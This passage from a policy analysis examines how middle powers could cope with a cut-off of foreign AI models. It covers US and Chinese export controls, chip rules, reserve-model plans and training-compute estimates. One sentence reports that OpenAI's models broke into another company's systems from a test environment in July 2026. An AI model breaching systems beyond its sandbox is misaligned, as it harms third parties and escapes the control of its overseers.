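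The institutes had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of them. The gap is also narrowing. But even a delay of several months gives defenders time to find and repair flaws, which was the purpose of Glasswing. A developer running a closed service can also watch for misuse and suspend an account, but can do neither once someone has downloaded the weights. RUSI criticises the American approach but accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers, such as giving vetted experts versions with fewer safeguards.

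Nationality is harder to defend as the test. The June order barred Canadian lawyers and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, but if the company had been able to tell foreign users from Americans, the order would have left the model open to American criminals. Anthropic argued that no known safeguard is perfect, so no developer could release anything if the government recalled a model over every narrow way around its safeguards. It wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases, but through a statutory process based on technical evidence.

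Woodward and Rogoyski add that attackers have so far mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and systems that nobody had updated. They also note that OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026 from OpenAI's own test environment. Restricting foreign customers would not have prevented that. The evidence for limiting the least guarded versions to vetted users is much stronger than the evidence for barring all foreigners from a guarded one.

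### Export-grade models

A supplier can sell foreign customers a weaker version instead of refusing them altogether. American software companies did this in the 1990s, when export rules treated strong encryption as a munition. Netscape's browser came in a domestic edition with 128-bit keys and an international one with 40-bit keys, which a well-equipped attacker could break. Many websites still supported this "export-grade" encryption long after the rules had changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit that support to decrypt connections between modern browsers and servers.

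An export-grade AI model would be one that its developer had weakened or given stricter filters for customers in certain countries. Much of the technology already exists. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and when Fable's filters block a request, the system passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A developer could set those filters according to the customer's country as well as the content of the request. Anthropic has not announced an export-grade model, although for a few days in late June only American organisations could use Mythos 5.

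Chinese developers have begun to reduce what their models can do. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot are less capable of attacking computer systems, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. It isn't clear that customers in China get stronger versions, so the models may be weaker for everyone.

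A foreign government would immediately notice a cut-off, but it might not notice that its ministries were using a weaker model than their American counterparts, particularly if the difference appeared only in a few sensitive tasks. To find out, it would need to test the service regularly and compare the results with those from the American version.

### The chip rule of November 2026

The Trump administration eventually replaced the diffusion rule with its own, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. BIS had confirmed on 31 May that companies based in China, or with a Chinese parent, need a licence to receive advanced chips wherever they operate (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips in someone else's data centre in Malaysia. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant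 to stop companies from using such rentals to get round the restrictions on physical shipments.

Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other embargoed states. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On the assumptions used above, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Sites that work as one system count as a single data centre, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked buildings.

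The rule reaches well beyond Chinese companies. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), which interprets the rule's text and preamble, an exporter must get information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre will not provide it, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about any prohibited use. The preamble also covers a customer from outside China that rents computing power and supplies models to a Chinese company. Selling to Chinese clients could therefore affect a middle-power developer's own supply of American chips.

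About 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington suspects of letting chips leak to China, though shipments to American companies there can be exempt. Under separate terms for the United Arab Emirates, only transactions between approved entities are exempt. The commerce secretary can designate more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser's office (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

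These terms are easier for many countries than those of 2025. There are no national caps, and Poland no longer ranks below Germany. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. Washington dropped its only published rule on weights five months after showing it could cut off access to a model by letter.

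BIS may lack the authority to regulate computing services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The bureau's announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale interprets this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement within the government.

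### China's draft controls

Beijing may restrict Chinese models too. In early July, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that officials had discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Later that month, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech, which some observers took as a promise to keep releasing weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) pointed out that the speech also called for security and control, and concluded that Beijing had not decided how to balance these with openness.

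On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would require licences to export the weights and core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists them as at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on some recognised measure.

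The diffusion rule also used the first figure, and no Chinese model was thought to have reached it by October. The largest had used about a fifth as much. But four Chinese models already had more than two trillion parameters, and the top-ten test is so loosely worded that officials could apply it to many others. The draft does not cover weights that are already public, which gives companies a reason to publish theirs quickly.

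*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that China's draft rules would not restrict websites, apps or programming interfaces. Washington did roughly the opposite in June, when it cut off a service. For a country that wants a fallback model, the Chinese approach could be more damaging, because it would restrict future weights, which the country could run itself, and leave it with a service that Beijing could restrict later.

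The licence requirement was still a proposal in mid-November, after the consultation had closed, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, so Beijing was not blocking models just because they were open. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the draft as Beijing showing that it could block open models.

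### The rules at the start of December 2026

| Subject | Position | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced American chips | Licences for about 45 countries, and for companies from China and other embargoed states anywhere | US government |
| Renting American chips to Chinese companies | Licence to supply data centres above the limit, since 19 November | US government |
| Weights of closed American models | Special control repealed on 19 November | Mainly the developer |
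| Foreign use of American models | No general rule; the June order ended on 30 June | The developer, unless the government intervenes |
| Review before release | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | The developer and the US government |
| Advanced Chinese models | Registration before export; licences proposed; online access exempt from the proposal | Chinese government |

These decisions are ad hoc, and officials took most of them in response to a particular danger or loophole. A country that loses access has no international body to appeal to and no right to advance warning. A state leaving the non-proliferation treaty must give three months' notice, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes to cut off its foreign customers. The November chip rule took effect on the day of publication and may still change, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already provide Chinese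 companies with more computing power than the rule permits have until 17 February to obtain a licence.

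## What would a country need to replace foreign AI after a cut-off?

A government that loses a foreign model at 90 minutes' notice can use only what it already has. It needs a substitute model, chips to run it, and people who can move ministries and hospitals onto it. In May 2026, a month before the cut-off, Ward-Jackson and McBride proposed that European states jointly prepare all three. Other analysts think such a reserve would be unnecessary, or far too small to matter.

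### A reserve shared by willing states

Ward-Jackson and McBride propose a coalition of willing countries, because they expect an attempt to get all of Europe to agree would fail as earlier attempts at coordination did. To join, a country would need its own organisation that can build and adapt open models. France has the company Mistral. Germany could use its Sovereign Tech Agency, which is good at maintaining software, and Britain could expand its Incubator for AI, its AI Security Institute or both. These bodies have little in common, and a country could apparently qualify with one that has never trained a large model.

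The plan has five parts. A permanent laboratory would distil and fine-tune the leading open-weight models, as Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION programme has done with LLaMA and Qwen. Members would invest in shared computing capacity and valuable datasets on their own territory. They would train specialists for every stage of the work, from data preparation to safety testing. Governments would buy some open-source AI and practise switching between suppliers. Finally, they would agree in advance on what counts as a crisis and how to respond.

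This is hedging in Levite and Dalton's terms. The fifth element even resembles the plan that their threshold states have for turning capability into weapons quickly once leaders decide to.

The trigger may be the hardest part to agree on. Ward-Jackson and McBride mention sudden export restrictions, diverging regulation and the loss of model access in critical sectors. They want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Article 5 lets each member decide what help to give, and NATO has invoked it only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The June cut-off would have been a difficult case. Americans lost the models too, and Fable 5 was back after 19 days, most of which a dozen governments might have spent discussing whether it was an emergency.

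Separate triggers for switching to a stored model and for training a new one would make this easier. A ministry can switch back from a stored model the next day, so each country could decide that for itself. Training a new model would take an expensive cluster of chips away from other users for months, so only that decision needs the whole coalition's agreement.

### Running a stored model

The quickest fallback is an open-weight model that the country downloaded before the crisis. If the servers and staff are ready, it could probably replace the foreign AI within days or weeks. Storing the file is easy. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fit on a single large hard disk.

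Running the model is harder. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for one installation. They put the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 a chip. At that rate, 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million.

The number of installations a government needs depends on what people use the model for. Suppose that 500,000 officials share the service over an eight-hour day and that each chip produces 500 tokens (word fragments) a second. These figures are invented for illustration. If each official uses 5,000 tokens a day, enough for a few long answers, the government needs three installations. If officials use AI agents that search files and write software, and each official uses 200,000 tokens a day, it needs about 109 installations with nearly 7,000 chips in total, costing $200 million to $350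 million. In both cases, it would need more installations to handle busy hours.

Anton Leicht notes in *Datacenter Delusions* that a government can't stockpile AI output for an emergency as it can oil, because it can't store answers to questions nobody has asked yet. Leicht distinguishes four levels of domestic computing capacity: enough to run a few specialised systems whose failure would be dangerous, to run all the AI a country uses, to train specialised models, or to train frontier models. Keeping essential services going requires only the first, but a government must decide which services are essential before it can work out how many chips to buy.

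It also has to make sure those services can switch models. Engineers write software to suit the way a particular model behaves, and a replacement may not follow the same instructions correctly or may return answers in a different format. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and also keep an open-weight model. For security-critical work, they recommend regularly testing the switch to a model run within the country.

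They also advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights. In July 2026 there were reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, so a country using one through an American hosting company could lose that service too. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president gave national security agencies similar instructions to use models from several suppliers and keep control of the systems that run them.

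A stored model keeps working, but its knowledge stops at the date of its training. Engineers can connect it to newer documents or fine-tune it, which Woodward and Rogoyski think would cost less than $10 million per model. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. The same servers could therefore run a better fallback model each year, as long as somebody keeps publishing better weights.

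### Training a new model

Training a replacement from scratch takes much longer. You can estimate the minimum time by dividing the number of operations in the training run by the number that the chips perform each second. The largest run known to Epoch AI in September 2026 was that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about that of an H100, and uses them at 40 per cent of that speed:

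100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

With 10,000 chips the same run would take about four years.

Grok 4, the model with the largest known training run, came out in July 2025. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for training, so there has probably been a larger run since. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives unofficial estimates for frontier models: about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 2026, probably including Mythos 5, and a projected 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028.

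However, matching an old model gets easier over time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research that found better methods halve the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. If that rate held, matching Grok 4's performance would have required a quarter as many operations sixteen months later.

| Training run | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 700,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
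| 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations (Grok 4's performance after two halvings) | 1 year | 36 days | 5 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 4 years | 145 days | 21 days |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ (2026 frontier, unofficial) | 10 years | 1 year | 54 days |
| 2 × 10²⁸ (2028 frontier, projected) | 160 years | 16 years | 2.3 years |

The last column corresponds to the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic at a cost of about $35 billion. A middle power with 100,000 chips could match a model from 2025 fairly quickly but would need a year to match one from 2026. Training computation at the frontier has also been growing about fivefold a year, so it would nearly double during a 145-day run.

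The number of operations is only a rough guide to quality. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 much better than smaller models such as GPT-5, even though xAI had trained it on more data than any earlier model. The fast times in the table's first row hold only if the country's engineers know the improved methods, many of which developers keep secret.

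### What the calculation leaves out

The table gives the time for one successful run on chips that are already working. Developers first run many smaller experiments to decide how to train the model. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI counts only the final run, but thinks GPT-5 probably needed more computation than GPT-4.5 once the experiments are included.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that it split its computing that year about equally between research and serving users. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments. A country that only wants to match an older model can skip some of these experiments by copying published methods, but it will still need trial runs.

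Training runs can also fail. If engineers had to abandon one after 60 days and start again, training would take 205 days instead of 145. They would need to collect and clean the data beforehand. After the main training, they would have to train the model to follow instructions and solve harder problems, often by having it generate many answers and rewarding the good ones. That stage usually uses the chips less efficiently than the 40 per cent assumed here. Safety testing would take additional time.

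The two fallbacks also need the same chips. After a cut-off, the country would need its cluster to run a stored model for everyone who had lost the foreign service. If this used half the chips, the 145-day training run would take 290 days.

Ward-Jackson and McBride say that their reserve would do useful work in normal times. This is sensible because an idle cluster that cost $4 billion and lasted five years would lose $800 million in value a year. But a cluster in regular use would already have users, and the government would have to displace some of them after a cut-off.

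If the cut-off covered foreign coding agents, engineers would also have to build the replacement with weaker ones. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, expects AI agents to outnumber human workers at frontier developers in 2027. Overall, a country with 100,000 chips and an experienced team would probably need closer to a year than to 145 days to match Grok 4, and a country without such a team might not manage it at all.

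### Adopting foreign AI without a fallback

Some economists would not spend money on any of this. In *The smart second mover*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo call a sovereign European model a costly mistake. They compare Europe with nineteenth-century Germany and the United States, which lagged behind Britain in technology but were large enough to profit from applying its inventions. They argue that if competition makes AI cheap, the profits may go to the companies that use it best. They would give tax breaks for adopting AI, pool industrial data, and require developers to offer standard interfaces so that customers could easily change supplier.

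Being able to switch models easily is a limited fallback. In June, a company that could move from Fable 5 to another American model kept working. Switching between American models would not help if the US government restricted all American developers at once.

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly argue that middle powers in general can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

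Two days after the cut-off, Pieter Garicano and Grimm (2026) restated the case for adoption in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*. They expect later restrictions to be narrower, and think heavy European use makes restrictions less likely because American companies would lobby to keep their customers, as Nvidia does over chip sales to China. They add that anyone who wants a European model should explain why it would do better than Meta, which still hasn't caught up despite spending $125 billion on chips this year, more than Germany spends on defence.

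The comparison with Meta is a strong argument against trying to build a frontier model. The lobbying argument is weaker, because the US government accepted losses for an American company in June. It also isn't clear how much the lost revenue influenced the government's decision to restore access.

Garicano and Grimm also found it painful to go back from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, even for tasks where the older model had once seemed helpful. They conclude that Europeans should not have to buy weaker European models. But a country that followed their advice and used the best foreign models everywhere would lose the most in a cut-off.

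### A European stack, or a joint frontier model

The most comprehensive alternative is EuroStack, a plan for Europe to build its own digital infrastructure. Bertelsmann Stiftung, the German foundation behind the EuroStack study, puts the cost at around €300 billion over roughly a decade (*EuroStack*). Ward-Jackson and McBride give the same number in dollars. According to TelecomTV's *Europe aims for digital independence with EuroStack*, half of the money should come by 2030. An article from the Brussels think tank CEPS (2025) proposes a fund that would start with €10 billion for demonstration projects and combine public, private and philanthropic money.

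The plan is attractive because it covers chips and cloud services as well as models. A supplier state can withhold any of these, so a country that replaces only the model is still exposed. But €300 billion over ten years is €30 billion a year, which has to cover far more than AI and is less than a third of what Meta is spending on chips alone.

Leicht estimates that a narrower and more ambitious project, a frontier developer owned jointly by a group of democracies, would cost about $500 billion over four years. Of that, $275 billion to $300 billion would pay for around three million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and secure data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts. Another $65 billion would pay for about 3,000 staff, many of them hired away from American developers.

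He also budgets $25 billion for buying AI companies, $25 billion for renting computers until the new ones are ready, $13 billion for energy and $3 billion for foreign coding agents. The remaining $80 billion, which he calls "effectively a package of bribes", would pay for cheaper electricity, compensation for people who lose out and other measures to keep voters' support.

The members would probably be the EU, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea free to join later. They would depend on the United States for chips, and would protect themselves by threatening to withhold things that American chipmakers need, such as the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing advanced chips. If all went well, the project might have a frontier model about two years after its launch.

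Leicht says his figures could be off by a lot, though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. His total averages $125 billion a year, the same as Meta's chip budget, so the coalition would have to succeed where Meta has so far failed with a similar budget. In an interview with Tom Reed (2026), he estimated that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost.

Leicht doesn't expect governments to do this. For now, he recommends that they negotiate access and make themselves useful to American AI companies, for instance by supplying parts and data centres. But he argues that only the project would protect a country if frontier AI became decisive and Washington stayed unreliable.

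### A cheaper portfolio

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several cheaper measures, which they think even a country starting with little AI capability could afford. Domestic servers running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which is consistent with the sums above for half a million officials. Independent testing and skilled staff would cost tens of millions a year.

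Small countries could share some of these costs. They would also need to keep the people who run the reserve busy between crises. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others make binding commitments to buy from one another, which would give their AI companies regular customers.

Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate terms of access with supplier states, namely published criteria, consultation before any restriction, exemptions for allies and remedies if access ends. Domestic computing capacity cannot provide these. Supplier states might not keep their promises in a crisis, but even a few weeks' notice would help a country that has a stored model and no practice in using it.

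| Strategy | Approximate cost | What the country could use after a cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption without a fallback | No reserve to pay for | Another foreign model, if one is available |
| Layered portfolio | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for servers, plus tens of millions a year | A stored model for essential services |
| AI latency | No published total; a 100,000-chip cluster costs $3 billion to $5 billion | A stored model, then perhaps a newly trained one |
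| European stack | €300 billion over ten years | European services, once they exist |
| Joint frontier model | $500 billion over four years | A frontier model, after about two years |

The last two would do little to help a country that began them after losing access. The portfolio and AI latency overlap, and a government could start with the portfolio and add a training cluster later.

### Is anything less than the frontier "sovereignty theatre"?

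Leicht uses this phrase for sovereignty strategies that stop short of competing at the frontier, particularly the "fast follower" strategy, in which a national developer stays a few months behind. He argues that if Washington keeps the best models to itself, the follower can no longer study or distil them, and a second-best model won't protect a country from those that have the best. If Washington doesn't restrict the best models, importing them is cheaper.

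He added on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a follower would make enemies in Washington by publishing its models. American security officials would have only about four months to prepare defences before everyone had each new capability, and American companies would have the same four months to earn money from it.

In a reply on his blog, *The Future's Not Set*, Ward-Jackson calls Leicht's essay the best thing written on the subject but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing.

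The interruption in June was temporary, a case Leicht's argument leaves out by assuming that access is either closed for good or dependably open. In such a case, a reserve works like insurance. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a stored model would save essential services $25 million for each day without foreign AI. Over 19 days it would save $475 million, so a reserve costing $100 million a year would pay for itself if the chance of such a cut-off were above 21 per cent a year. If the interruption lasted 200 days, a chance of 2 per cent would be enough. A new model that takes a year to train would not be ready before either interruption ended.

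How good the fallback must be depends on the task. A model that summarises patient records or translates documents is just as useful whether or not someone abroad has a better one. Woodward and Rogoyski say the same of much routine cyber defence, such as sorting through activity logs and deciding which flaws to repair first. But Leicht is right about tasks where the result depends on beating an opponent. Garicano and Grimm point out that in trading, legal work and competition between firms, a slightly better model can bring a much larger reward. In cyber defence, Woodward and Rogoyski call a weaker fallback "a floor, not parity" because an attacker with a frontier model may find flaws that the fallback misses.

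Even an essential service such as a hospital will not keep running on an older, stored model if it has reorganised its work around something only the newest model can do. To avoid this, it would have to limit its critical systems to tasks the stored model can handle, or keep enough trained staff to do the work by hand. Either way, it would give up some of the benefit of better AI.

The disagreement is smaller than Leicht's phrase suggests. He accepts that fast followers offer secure access where the frontier doesn't matter, and he would encourage them if ordinary economic policy could support them. Ward-Jackson and McBride reject sovereignty as a goal and ask only that Europe be able to keep essential services running. "Theatre" fairly describes a government that spends billions on a second-rate national model and claims to be independent, but not one that spends $200 million to keep its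 hospitals and tax offices working, provided it doesn't promise that the same system will protect it from an attacker with a frontier model.

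## How much of that capacity do middle powers have?

Many middle powers could run a substitute model for part of their government, but none has yet trained one on the scale of the American models cut off in June. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers places where, by outside estimates, no local developer had used 10²⁶ operations to train a model by 30 July 2026. It treats France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere as borderline cases, though both are below that threshold.

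The broadest evidence on what governments are building comes from an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The April 2026 edition listed 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post in the newsletter Consensus Drift by one of the index's compilers. By June the index listed 184 projects.

### What the Sovereign AI Index measures

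CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) leaves out the United States and China. Its methodology requires projects to have documented government support, a national purpose and a real investment in computing, models or data. The minimum is low, at $2 million of public money for infrastructure and $250,000 for a model or dataset. The computers must be in the country or its region, but an American company may run them.

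The number of projects is therefore a poor guide to capacity. One French entry is a €25 million supercomputer extension with 112 AMD chips, which is more than the 64 that Moonshot recommends for one installation of Kimi K3 but not enough for two. Japan's planned centre for robot AI also counts as one project, but it would have 27,500 much newer chips.

The investment totals have a different problem, because they combine money already spent with signed contracts and announced plans. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounted for over two-thirds of disclosed investment in the April edition. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the August update, puts their share at nearly two-thirds and that of the ten largest spenders at about 90 per cent.

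Abu Dhabi's government cloud shows that a budget can be a misleading measure of computing capacity. The index lists the project at $3.54 billion with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, or up to about $885,000 a chip. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a large cluster costs $30,000 to $50,000 a chip. The budget matches the 13 billion dirhams that Abu Dhabi announced for its whole digital-government strategy, so most of it probably pays for things other than the cluster.

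In April about 70 per cent of projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involved an American company. By August the share with a disclosed foreign partner had fallen to 63 per cent. Nvidia's share of infrastructure projects also fell, from 52 to 45 per cent.

This may not mean that countries are becoming more independent. CNAS counts the maker of a project's main chips as a partner even if it has no formal partnership with the government, but only once somebody has named the maker. The entry for a planned Spanish health supercomputer, for instance, lists Spanish and EU partners but no chip supplier. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any such computing project outside China becoming wholly independent of American technology soon.

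The change is clearer for models. By June the index included 21 projects to train a model from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) says all of these models are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Most other projects adapt a foreign open-weight model. Of the 25 that disclose which model they use, 14 use Meta's Llama.

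Some of the models trained from scratch are already useful. For example, the canton of Ticino fine-tuned Switzerland's Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model translated them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

### Japan: a large centre due in 2028

Japan has committed public money to Noetra, a new company that is to build AI models for robots and other machines. *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots*, a July 2026 news report, puts the government's allocation at ¥387.3 billion ($2.4 billion) up to March 2027. Noetra plans a 140-megawatt data centre with 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips.

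A Rubin chip is roughly four times as fast as an H100 at the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the centre would match about 110,000 H100s. On the assumptions above, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in a little over four months. But construction doesn't start until April 2027, and Verdict's *Nvidia and Noetra join Japan in launching national AI infrastructure* gives June 2028 as the planned opening date.

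Noetra intends to finish its first model, for language and reasoning, by March 2027, so it will have to train that model on chips that others own. ABCI 3.0, a public AI supercomputer in Japan, has had 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips since early 2025, and Japanese companies such as SoftBank have their own clusters. Japan also has people who have trained a large model from scratch, since the National Institute of Informatics completed one with 172 billion parameters in 2024.

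Noetra's ownership is mostly domestic. Its 44 investors include Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda, and its engineers come from its core members, the developer Preferred Networks and a national research institute. This gives it experienced staff, as long as companies that compete with one another keep lending it good people.

Nvidia will supply the centre's processors, network and much of its software, according to IT-Online's *Japan, Nvidia launch world’s first national AI infrastructure* (2026). Brookings concludes that the centre will remain exposed to American jurisdiction. However, Noetra plans to share its trained weights widely with Japanese developers, who could keep using their copies whatever happens to Noetra's chip supply.

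### South Korea: finished models and a very large order

South Korea has made more progress so far. Its science ministry runs a competition in which groups of companies and universities build national models with public support. The ministry is strict about what counts as Korean, and in January 2026 it eliminated the internet company Naver's team, whose model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

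A team led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1 from scratch and published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The model has 519 billion parameters but uses 33 billion of them for each token. According to its entry in the index, training on about 10 trillion tokens took around 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, which SK Telecom had bought itself.

You can estimate the size of this run with a standard rule of thumb, six operations for each active parameter and each token:

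6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a fiftieth of 10²⁶ and a 250th of Grok 4's run. Grok 4's run would take about 26 years on 1,536 chips. The team has shown it can manage a large training run, but it would need far more hardware to match the American models.

In October 2025 Nvidia announced that South Korea would get more than 260,000 of its chips. Naver was to receive about 60,000, and the government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai about 50,000 each. The companies want many of theirs for factories, cars and chip design, so the government could not simply treat the total as one national cluster. The government's own first purchase, in 2025, was about 13,000 chips, which three Korean cloud companies run.

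South Korea also has several teams with recent experience building AI models. Brookings, citing the science ministry, reports that Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. For 2025, the ministry counted eight notable models from South Korea, 35 from China and 59 from the United States.

South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI in June 2025, and its lead strategist wants no critical part of the system to depend on a foreign company or government, according to the British think tank Chatham House. South Korea is closer to that goal than most middle powers. Korean companies make much of the memory in advanced AI chips, and SK Telecom's team includes Rebellions, a Korean designer of chips for running models. But SK Telecom trained its A.X K1 model on Nvidia chips.

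### France and the European Union: one developer and several tenders

Mistral is the European company closest to being able to train a replacement. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model with 675 billion parameters, trained from scratch on about 3,000 H200s. Mistral's largest shareholder is the Dutch company ASML, which held about 11 per cent when it invested in 2025, though Mistral also has American investors.

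Mistral is also building its own data centres. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million from seven banks, none of them American, for a site near Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each is about two and a half times as fast as an H100. Using the whole site, Mistral would need about 14 months for a training run the size of Grok 4's. Once the computation needed to match Grok 4's performance has halved twice, Mistral could match it in three and a half months.

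That is the strongest training capacity any European developer is likely to control soon, but Mistral may not be free to use all of it. Brookings notes that the company increasingly sells computing capacity and hosts other developers' models, and that it depends on Microsoft for financing and customers. In an emergency, those customers would need the same chips as the training run.

Europe's largest public AI computer, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and has been running since 2025. Scientists use it for climate models and other research as well as AI, so governments could train a fallback model on it only by displacing that work.

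The European Union wants much larger sites, called AI gigafactories, with about 100,000 chips each. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. A total of €30 billion for seven sites would be about €4.3 billion each, which is in line with Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for a cluster of that size.

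Brookings says the public commitment has fallen since February 2025, when the Commission spoke of €20 billion. Member states are competing to host the sites and to have their own companies lead them. Even if all seven open, they would together have only as many chips (700,000) as Amazon's largest data centre for Anthropic, though the chips may be of different generations. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry.

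### The United Arab Emirates: rich in chips that others run

The UAE has reportedly invested $148 billion in AI since the start of 2024 (Joshi, 2026, *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*), some of it in projects abroad. Its main domestic project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which is to include a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE.

G42, an Emirati company chaired by the country's national security adviser, is building Stargate UAE, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. If Washington ordered OpenAI to stop serving foreigners, the order would also apply to the company's operations in Abu Dhabi. Oracle also runs the government cloud with more than 4,000 chips. These sites give the UAE faster service and local data storage, but little control over whether the service continues.

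The United States has obtained a lot from the UAE in return. In 2023 the Biden administration restricted chip exports to the UAE because of its close ties to Chinese technology companies. The UAE then reduced its use of Chinese equipment and aligned its security rules with America's. Joshi concludes that this has deepened the UAE's reliance on Washington, though hosting American computers and investing in American companies also give it some leverage over Washington.

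The UAE's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, from scratch and released it in 2023. But it trained the model on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon's cloud, so it depended on an American service. CNAS also lists the UAE among five countries with projects that build on Qwen.

G42 could become a more independent developer if it keeps enough chips for itself. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions. The full amount would be about two and a half times Mistral's order. The UAE would also need to keep its researchers, many of whom it has recruited from abroad.

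### India: many chips and even more people

India hosts 11 projects in the index, more than any other country. Joshi reports that by early 2026 its national AI programme offered about 38,000 chips, all from American suppliers. The chips are of several makes and are spread across different private cloud companies, so nobody could link them all into one training cluster.

The 38,000 chips would also provide little for each person if the whole population had to rely on them as a fallback. Running day and night at the illustrative rate used above, 500 tokens a second each, they would produce about 1.6 trillion tokens a day. That is roughly 1,200 tokens for each of India's 1.4 billion people, enough for one or two long answers. The same chips could easily support a few essential services.

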